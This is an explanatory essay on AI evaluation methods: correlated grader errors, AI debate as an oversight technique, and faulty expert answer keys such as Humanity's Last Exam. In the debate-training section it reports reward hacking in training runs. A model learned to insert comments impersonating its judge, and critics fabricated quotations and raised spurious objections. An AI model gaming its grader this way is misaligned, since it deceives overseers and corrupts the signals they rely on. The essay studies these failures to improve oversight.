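(2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p = 0.9

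Small panels rarely produce enough labels for this. With 300 claims, about the size of Forum AI's factual test set, each agreement rate has a margin of error of nearly six points. That is about the difference between 58% and 52%, so the estimated weights could be badly wrong.

### When graders make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that graders make errors independently. Suppose six graders with 60% accuracy say a claim is true and one with 90% accuracy says it is false. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand and the errors are independent, it is now 56% likely to be true. But if all six rely on the same outdated guideline and always give the same verdict, they count as one grader, and the probability falls to 14%.

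Shared errors also distort reliability estimates based on agreement. If the two graders with 60% accuracy in the earlier example copied each other, they would agree on every claim. Their estimated accuracy would then be 100%, and the real expert's would be 58%.

Researchers have measured the problem in panels of model graders. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

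n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten graders built from five small open models on which of two answers was better. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error. It doesn't mean that a smaller panel would be just as accurate.

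*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models judging how pairs of sentences relate were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges who were individually as accurate. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors.

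Human experts can also share errors, since they learn from the same textbooks. Several of the papers on the Spanish plume, for example, repeated the same wrong definition. Measuring these shared errors requires answers more trustworthy than the panel's own, and such answers are hard to find in fields that have to rely on panels.

### When to report a split

A single verdict makes sense if a second look or a written rule settles the disagreement. If a phrase has several reasonable readings, researchers could instead report a verdict for each. For example, they might report that the Security Council claim is true if "most states" means most of those that have spoken on the subject, but not if it means most UN members.

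Some disagreements remain after everyone has seen the same evidence and applied the same rule. Goldfarb and colleagues send these to a larger group and, if that group is also divided, take a majority vote. They acknowledge that a single label hides ambiguity that may matter, and they plan to mark contested items in future.

A small panel's majority verdict can depend on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of all specialists would accept a claim, a majority would still reject it in about one in three randomly chosen panels of five. Reporting "three of five experts accepted this" is therefore more accurate than reporting "true", and more useful to a developer deciding whether to penalize a model for the claim.

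Model graders can help choose which verdicts to check again. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel of models has reached the wrong verdict on an item. The risk score rises when the models' confidence is low, when one model's verdict doesn't fit the others', or when small changes, such as swapping the order of the answers, affect the result. On a set of exam questions, the majority verdict was wrong 23% of the time overall but only 6% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. Experts could spend their limited time on the other half.

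## Debate before judges who do not know the field

Even a small panel needs specialists for every item it grades. Debate instead has a less knowledgeable judge decide between two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). For example, a layperson may not know that taking methotrexate daily for arthritis is wrong, but can follow a debater who quotes the leaflet's instruction to take it once a week. Lying should be harder than refuting a lie, because a debater defending a false answer has to protect every part of the case, while the opponent needs to expose only one faulty part.

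Debate could also make very long arguments manageable. Suppose a conclusion rests on five claims, each of those rests on five more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level then has 5^10, or nearly 10 million, claims. If the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false at each level, the judge has to check only one claim at the bottom. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder problems this way than by checking a full solution.

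Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single assigned answer, right or wrong. They typically assign the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a chatbot that gives its own best answer is right more than half the time on most subjects.

### An exchange about supersonic flight

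In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The statement labelled true was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which significantly constrained the existing market. The statement labelled false was that the government funded exploratory research but changed its priorities after concluding that such flights were not viable.

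The first debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that a 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land kept it off profitable routes across the country. The second debater replied that the research had failed to produce a reliable aircraft and said, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

A judge who knows nothing about aviation policy now has the easier task of deciding whether Concorde ever carried passengers, and many people know that it did. Debate is supposed to help by reducing a specialized question to one the judge can handle.

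The exchange also has problems that a judge could easily miss. The first debater said the 1973 ban constrained "a functioning market", but by its own account Concorde's commercial service began three years later. The second debater had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, because the rules tied each side to a general belief about the topic. Without that rule it could have made a much better case, because the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists verify them, and in this case the "false" statement is partly true.

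### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

The early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a setup in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can quote passages, and the judge knows the quotations are genuine.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two trials of short debates, and neither made judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a story hidden from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy and did better than model judges.

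*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full, so debaters lost this advantage. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

This difference matters in expert fields because laypeople may lack either facts or the knowledge to interpret them. A genuine quotation can supply a missing fact, such as the methotrexate schedule. Often, though, the evidence is public and laypeople don't know how to interpret it. In a debate about anticoagulants for a patient with a mechanical heart valve, the debater defending the wrong answer could accurately quote guidelines for atrial fibrillation. A layperson could confirm the quotation without realizing that it doesn't apply to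 this patient. Experiments that hide a story from the judge mainly test whether debate can supply missing facts.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a form of consultancy in which the strong model defended its own solution. Debate raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

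In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But judges may be unable to check objections in some specialized fields. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, but a layperson may have no way to do the same for a cancer treatment.

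Rebuttals may matter less in debate than hearing both sides. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Accuracy was about 77%, close to that of debate. If this holds in expert fields, a single well-informed objection would provide most of the benefit without further rounds of debate.

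There is little evidence yet from professional fields. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had models debate questions about contracts. Adding a model judge improved accuracy in all three of their setups, but the baseline was the same debate without a judge, so this doesn't show that debate beats asking a model directly.

### Ten technologies and 507 people

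Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without giving the debaters any hidden text. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten topics, including quantum computers, 3D bioprinting and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

Each participant first chose between a true and a false general belief about a topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the number who chose the true belief roughly equal to the number who chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and chose again. They could not look anything up.

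| | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

Consultancy, in which people hear from a single persuasive adviser, changed more minds than debate did, but about equally in both directions, so people became no more accurate. Of those who started with the right answer, 18 of 41 abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 after a debate. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

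The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Random second guesses probably don't explain it, because 35% of the people who were wrong switched their answers, compared with 11% of those who were right. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people, its final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups' final scores are also too close to show that one protocol produces more accurate judges.

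Accuracy differed greatly with prior beliefs. It rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. The second group gained more, but it had more room to improve and still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

The highest human accuracy came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues sorted answers they had already collected into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Under both methods, 14 more groups were right after the debate, so weighting by confidence gave slightly higher accuracy but did not increase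 the benefit of debate. The 62.5% is also about what one would expect from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time, roughly the average for everyone who read a debate on the question they answered.

Discussion added nothing measurable. People who talked in small groups after the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2% correct while becoming more confident.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the debated question and 58.4% on the other. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p was roughly 0.14, and 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the difference between the two experiments could plausibly be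 anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Some transfer is possible, but these data don't establish it.

### Models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had eight models judge the debates:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
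| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate could add little for the stronger models. All eight models were more accurate before reading any debate than the people were after reading one. For facts like these, a developer would get better labels by asking a model directly. Debate would be more useful on questions that models often get wrong, but this experiment contains few of them.

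The order of the arguments easily misled the three small models. Gemma chose the right statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first, but only 27.3% of the time when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so part of the difference may come from how each model handles conflicting instructions.

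### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on claims that people had stronger opinions about. The 121 claims were about COVID-19 and came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. Of the 68 judges, recruited from 650 candidates, half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones.

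Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, using sources the researchers supplied. Judges could question them during three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind.

| Correct before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
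| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

According to the abstract, debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. These figures are the percentage-point differences between final accuracy under debate and under consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, whereas it made sceptical judges more accurate. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

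When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. This may be because people who generally trust scientific authorities are also more inclined to trust an articulate adviser that cites sources, but the experiment didn't test this.

Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always reported 50%.

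The two studies test prior beliefs differently. Carro and colleagues wrote specific statements that follow from the general beliefs, and their two belief groups started 42 points apart. In the COVID-19 study, the groups started only two points apart. Someone who believes that masks work can't infer from that belief whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The COVID-19 study is therefore good evidence that debate can help people with different outlooks, but weaker evidence that debate can correct an error that follows from a person's outlook.

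### When the false side argues better

Debate can fail if a judge finds the false side more persuasive. Both human studies are somewhat reassuring, because people were much less likely to abandon a right answer when the debater faced an opponent. But the debaters were existing models following instructions, and no developer had trained them to persuade these particular judges.

Training debaters could help the honest side more than the dishonest one. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about stories and found that judges became about four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade produced no such improvement. This suggests that the debaters learned to inform judges as well as persuade them, at least when the debaters had a text to draw on.

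### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2019, an OpenAI team was looking for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluators lacked expertise, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. In 2020, Barnes identified a problem known as obfuscated arguments, in which an honest debater may be sure that a conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many plausible steps and hide the error in one that is very hard to check, so the opponent has nothing specific to show the judge.

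In a medical debate, one side might use a chain of 20 statistical assumptions to argue that a drug saves lives. A specialist on the other side might distrust the conclusion without knowing which assumption is wrong. Under the usual rules, the specialist has to challenge one assumption, and will probably choose a sound one and lose.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most mistaken, and the process repeats until it reaches something a judge can check.

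The estimator can now express doubt about the whole argument without locating the flaw. If it gives each of the 20 assumptions a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will struggle to find a probability it can prove wrong.

If the estimator had given each assumption 99% instead of 95%, the combined probability would have been 82%. The theoretical guarantees require honest arguments to be robust, meaning that their conclusions don't change this much when the probabilities change slightly. An expert with several independent lines of evidence could meet this requirement more easily than one who relies on a long chain of assumptions, even if the chain is sound.

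In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to follow this protocol on reading comprehension questions. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their starting model had only one billion parameters. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that incentives that are sound in theory don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how capable models would do.

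### Errors that judges share

Every judge may also make the same mistake, such as believing whichever argument is longer or sounds more authoritative. A debater that learns this can win while defending a false answer, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that a diverse jury would reduce the risk.

The evidence for juries is limited. Voting by three people helped in Carro and colleagues' study, but panels of seven models were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because groups with a correct majority sometimes switched to a wrong answer during discussion. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas.

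Even a diverse jury can share an error, as expert panels do. Laypeople from different backgrounds might all believe a false but confidently stated claim about drug metabolism.

### Training models with debate

Judge hacking becomes a bigger problem in training, where a model can try millions of arguments and learn which ones persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

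In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour, so six votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the critic received the remaining share, which would be 0.25 in this example.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. One trick was to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and so did the model:

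| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point improvement closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Staying near peak accuracy is probably more valuable, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

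The critic did not become an honest reviewer. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic eventually stopped conceding and looked for trivial ambiguities. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver then resorted to capital letters and accusations.

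Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which debate training also made answers more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Debate can thus improve a model's answers without producing criticism that a grader should trust. Nobody has yet shown that the benefits carry over to medical or legal claims, where a judge can't work out the answer independently and spurious objections could be much harder to dismiss than in mathematics.

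### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Almost all these experiments use questions with a known answer, because researchers need one to measure accuracy. In the human studies, someone had also chosen the claim to debate beforehand. A person grading a report with 100 claims doesn't know which ones to question, and debating all of them at 11 minutes each would take about 18 hours.

Debating every claim would also produce many false alarms. Half of the statements in Carro and colleagues' pairs are false by design, but real answers usually contain a smaller share of errors. Suppose 10 of the 100 claims are false and judges are right 70% of the time on both true and false claims, which was their overall accuracy on the COVID-19 claims. They would catch 7 of the 10 false claims and wrongly reject 27 of the 90 true ones, so only about a fifth of their rejections would be correct.

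Disputed claims are also difficult to judge because neither side may be simply right. In Carro and colleagues' study, one pair of general beliefs was about whether 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. The answer depends on whether a simple printed structure counts as an organ or only a working kidney would. A specialist might reject both statements or ask for a definition, but the judge had to pick one. Two equally long arguments can also make a fringe position look as well supported as a consensus.

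Rahman and colleagues excluded claims whose truth was likely to change over time. This made their labels more reliable but also removed many of the claims that experts were probably still arguing about. For such claims, researchers could measure whether judges' confidence after a debate matches the division among well-informed experts, or whether specialists on both sides agree that the debaters found the real point of disagreement, but neither human study did so.

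## Expert answer keys that proved wrong, and a way to revise them

Debate experiments, like most tests of AI systems, need an answer key, usually written by experts. If the key is wrong, a model loses points for a correct answer. Outside reviewers found many doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known AI benchmark, after its release. For DeepFact, a benchmark of claims from deep research reports, Huang and colleagues measured their experts' mistakes from the start and let models challenge the key.

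### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions on more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics and immunology to classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote them for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. The organizers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

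A question had to stump leading models before a person would review it. The author submitted the question with an answer and an explanation, up to six models tried to answer it, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the author's. On questions with a short exact answer, every model had to fail. On multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, since it might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

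Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and the organizers and some of the best reviewers made the final selection. Reviewers looked for questions that were precise, original and difficult. They did not have to check the author's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for a graduate-level problem.

Requiring questions to stump models lets wrong answers through more easily than right ones, because when the author's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed. Suppose authors submit 2,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong answers, and models fail to match 95% of the wrong answers but only 15% of the right ones. Then 95 questions with wrong answers pass, along with 285 with right answers, and the error rate rises from 5% to 25% (95/380).

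I made up those rates to illustrate the effect, but the overall pass rate in the example, 19%, is close to the exam's own.

### Four estimates of the error rate

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam paid the public to report errors until March 2025 and removed the ones they confirmed. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research still directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

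One disputed question concerns how long the contents of a single-dose ampule remain usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites United States Pharmacopeia standards. FutureHouse read the same standards and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, and that ampules are for immediate use. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects that the error came from a misleading slide on the website of California's pharmacy board, and notes that AI research tools often repeat it. Under this answer key, a model that relied on the slide would score higher than one that read the standards correctly.

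FutureHouse's objection to another question is weaker. The key says that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find a good source for this, but that doesn't make the claim false, because the behaviour may be recorded in an old paper that searches don't find.

Phan and colleagues later added their own estimates to the paper. Reviewers from leading American universities checked samples of 300 questions, and the questions' original authors could reply to objections. After the first sample, Phan and colleagues removed or revised questions with problems similar to those the reviewers had found, then drew a second sample. They also checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions in response to FutureHouse.

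| Who checked | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer objects | 25% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remains after several reviews and the author's reply | 18% |
| The exam's makers | All subjects | Disagreement remains after review and the author's reply | 15.4% |

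The two figures for biology, chemistry and health differ only because the makers counted objections under two different rules. Phan and colleagues defend the rule that gives 18%. They report several cases in which one reviewer knew of a crucial fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed, so a single objection may just reflect a gap in one person's knowledge. But question writers know their own questions best and have a reputation to protect, so they may talk reviewers out of valid objections. The true error rate could therefore be above or below 18%.

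If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. These errors hardly mattered when GPT-4o was scoring 2.7%, but they matter much more as models approach what Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page calls the "noise ceiling". Differences between the best models may then come from how often each one reproduces the key's mistakes.

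### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, while several models attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether to accept the question. For questions that seemed fixable, two teams independently proposed repairs, models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

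| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 |
| Revised, then accepted | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

Only 27% of the questions were left unchanged. Not all of the other 73% had wrong answers, since many revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, or the formatting.

The models' scores give a rough estimate of the share of text-only questions whose problem or answer the team changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If the whole improvement came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation for six other models gives 24–29%. These figures are close to FutureHouse's estimate, although they cover every subject and include questions whose wording changed but whose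 answer did not.

Some corrections seem clear. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Other corrections are debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up language models by having a small model draft text and a large one accept or reject each piece. One question asked how often a model doing both jobs would accept its own draft. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that computer chips perform the two steps slightly differently and produce small numerical discrepancies. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. But Phan and colleagues chose to include questions that draw on hands-on experience,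 and an engineer who had run this test might defend the original answer.

The higher scores don't prove that the revised answers are right. The team found suspect questions by looking for extreme disagreement between models and the answer key, and models also proposed some of the repairs. Scores would also rise if the experts sometimes accepted a mistake that several models shared. Alibaba also develops Qwen models, but the revisions don't appear to favour the Qwen model in the comparison. It gained 8.2 points, and four of the six other models gained more.

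Among questions that failed the first check, the reviewers marked most engineering and humanities answers as uncertain. In mathematics and biology, they could usually reach a verdict, and they marked 37–38% of the answers as wrong. Zhai and colleagues published the uncertain questions with notes on the kind of expert who might resolve them, which is more informative than deleting the questions or guessing the answers.

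The exam's makers have also kept revising it. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, the exam's regularly updated edition. Scale Labs reports a year of corrections based on internal checks and outside experts' feedback, and says some easy questions were replaced with harder ones. Those replacements could bring back wrong answers. An answer in the key is more likely to be right when several models reach it independently, so removing questions that models can solve raises the share of wrong answers among the rest. The new questions therefore need more careful checking than the old ones received.

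HLE-Diamond is a smaller revision with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one of nine tests in an overall index of model ability, so errors in the HLE-Diamond answer key could affect a widely used ranking.

### Hidden test claims for experts

DeepFact uses a model's disagreement with the answer key as a reason to check the key again, whereas the original exam used it as a sign that the question was hard.

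Huang and colleagues first had to find out how reliable their experts were. Each expert wrote six research questions in a field where they had published as first author, such as control theory or public health. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and the expert picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies only about five experts.

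Among its 621 claims are 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers planted errors in 120 of these by altering real sentences from the reports. They based the alterations on mistakes that research agents had made in a pilot:

| Kind of mistake | Original claim | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | One study covers genes that spread antibiotic resistance, and another covers less mobile ones | The two studies switch places |
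| Analysing evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria | About one per 300 |
| Generalizing | Perseverance was one factor in language learners' listening scores | Perseverance was the main factor |

Making such a claim takes little expertise, because the researcher only has to confirm that the alteration made the sentence wrong. The other 23 test claims are true, narrow statements with explicit citations, and both a model and a person confirmed that the sources support them. After the study, the experts saw how the researchers had made all 143 claims and agreed with the verdict on all but one.

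The experts knew that the reports contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they still judged only 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Marking every claim as wrong would have scored 120 of 143, or 84%.

The low score therefore comes mostly from missed errors. The experts caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53% to 73%. They caught 64 if they recognized all 23 true claims, and 87 if they wrongly rejected every one. The actual share is probably nearer 53%, since experts are unlikely to have rejected every narrow, well-cited claim.

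For the same reason, 60.8% isn't an estimate of how often the experts were right about ordinary claims. Excluding the planted errors, only 27% of the test set's claims were unsupported. An expert who accepted every supported claim and caught only 53% of the unsupported ones would still be right about 87% of the time on those claims.

### Challenging the key before scoring

Huang and colleagues call their procedure audit-then-score. It starts with the experts' own labels and works as follows:

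1. A model, called the challenger, checks every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning behind the current label and decides which is stronger.
4. The benchmark's maintainers update the key, then score the challenger against the new version.

In the main experiment, the auditors were the same experts who had written the original labels. The researchers told them that both they and the models could be wrong, but didn't tell them how good each model was. The challengers were SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent, followed by two versions of DeepFact-Eval, an agent the team designed for checking claims.

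| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | About 86% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the initial labelling. Each round had fewer disputes, and the experts spent less time on each one. By the second audit, they spent roughly 30% as long on a claim as they had at the start, probably because they already knew the reports and the evidence.

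A developer with little expert time could audit only some of the disputes and still remove many errors. In a simulation based on the recorded decisions, auditing a random 75% of disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for auditing all of them. Auditing 25% gave 76.2%.

### What happened in the first audit

Huang and colleagues report how often the expert and the model were right before the first audit and what the expert decided afterwards. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

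| Expert's first verdict | Model's verdict | Expert's verdict after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts were right about 87 claims (60.8%) before the audit and 115 (80.4%) afterwards. Because of the model, they corrected 32 wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones. The model alone was right about 104 claims (73%), so the experts and the model together did better than either alone.

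On the 63 claims where either the expert or the model, but not both, was right at first, the experts reached the right final verdict 51 times. Always accepting the model's verdict would have been right 40 times, so the experts weren't simply deferring to it. But always siding with whichever verdict called the claim wrong might have worked just as well. Because 84% of the hidden claims contain planted errors, that rule would be right about 53 times if the disputed claims had the same mixture as the rest. The experts' 51 correct decisions are therefore weak evidence of skill at weighing arguments.

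The audit also corrected none of the 16 claims that both the expert and the model had judged wrongly. The procedure reopens only disputed claims, so an error that the expert and the challenger share stays in the key until a later challenger disagrees.

### Are experts better auditors than labellers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers. In their experiment, experts produced better labels after they had seen the models' arguments. But several other things changed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the auditor role caused the improvement.

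The experts saw the same claims up to four times. They might have corrected some mistakes on a second reading without help, especially if they got tired during the first round, as the pilot's annotators did over long sessions. The study had no group that rechecked its labels without seeing a model's verdict, so it can't separate the benefit of another look from the benefit of the model's arguments.

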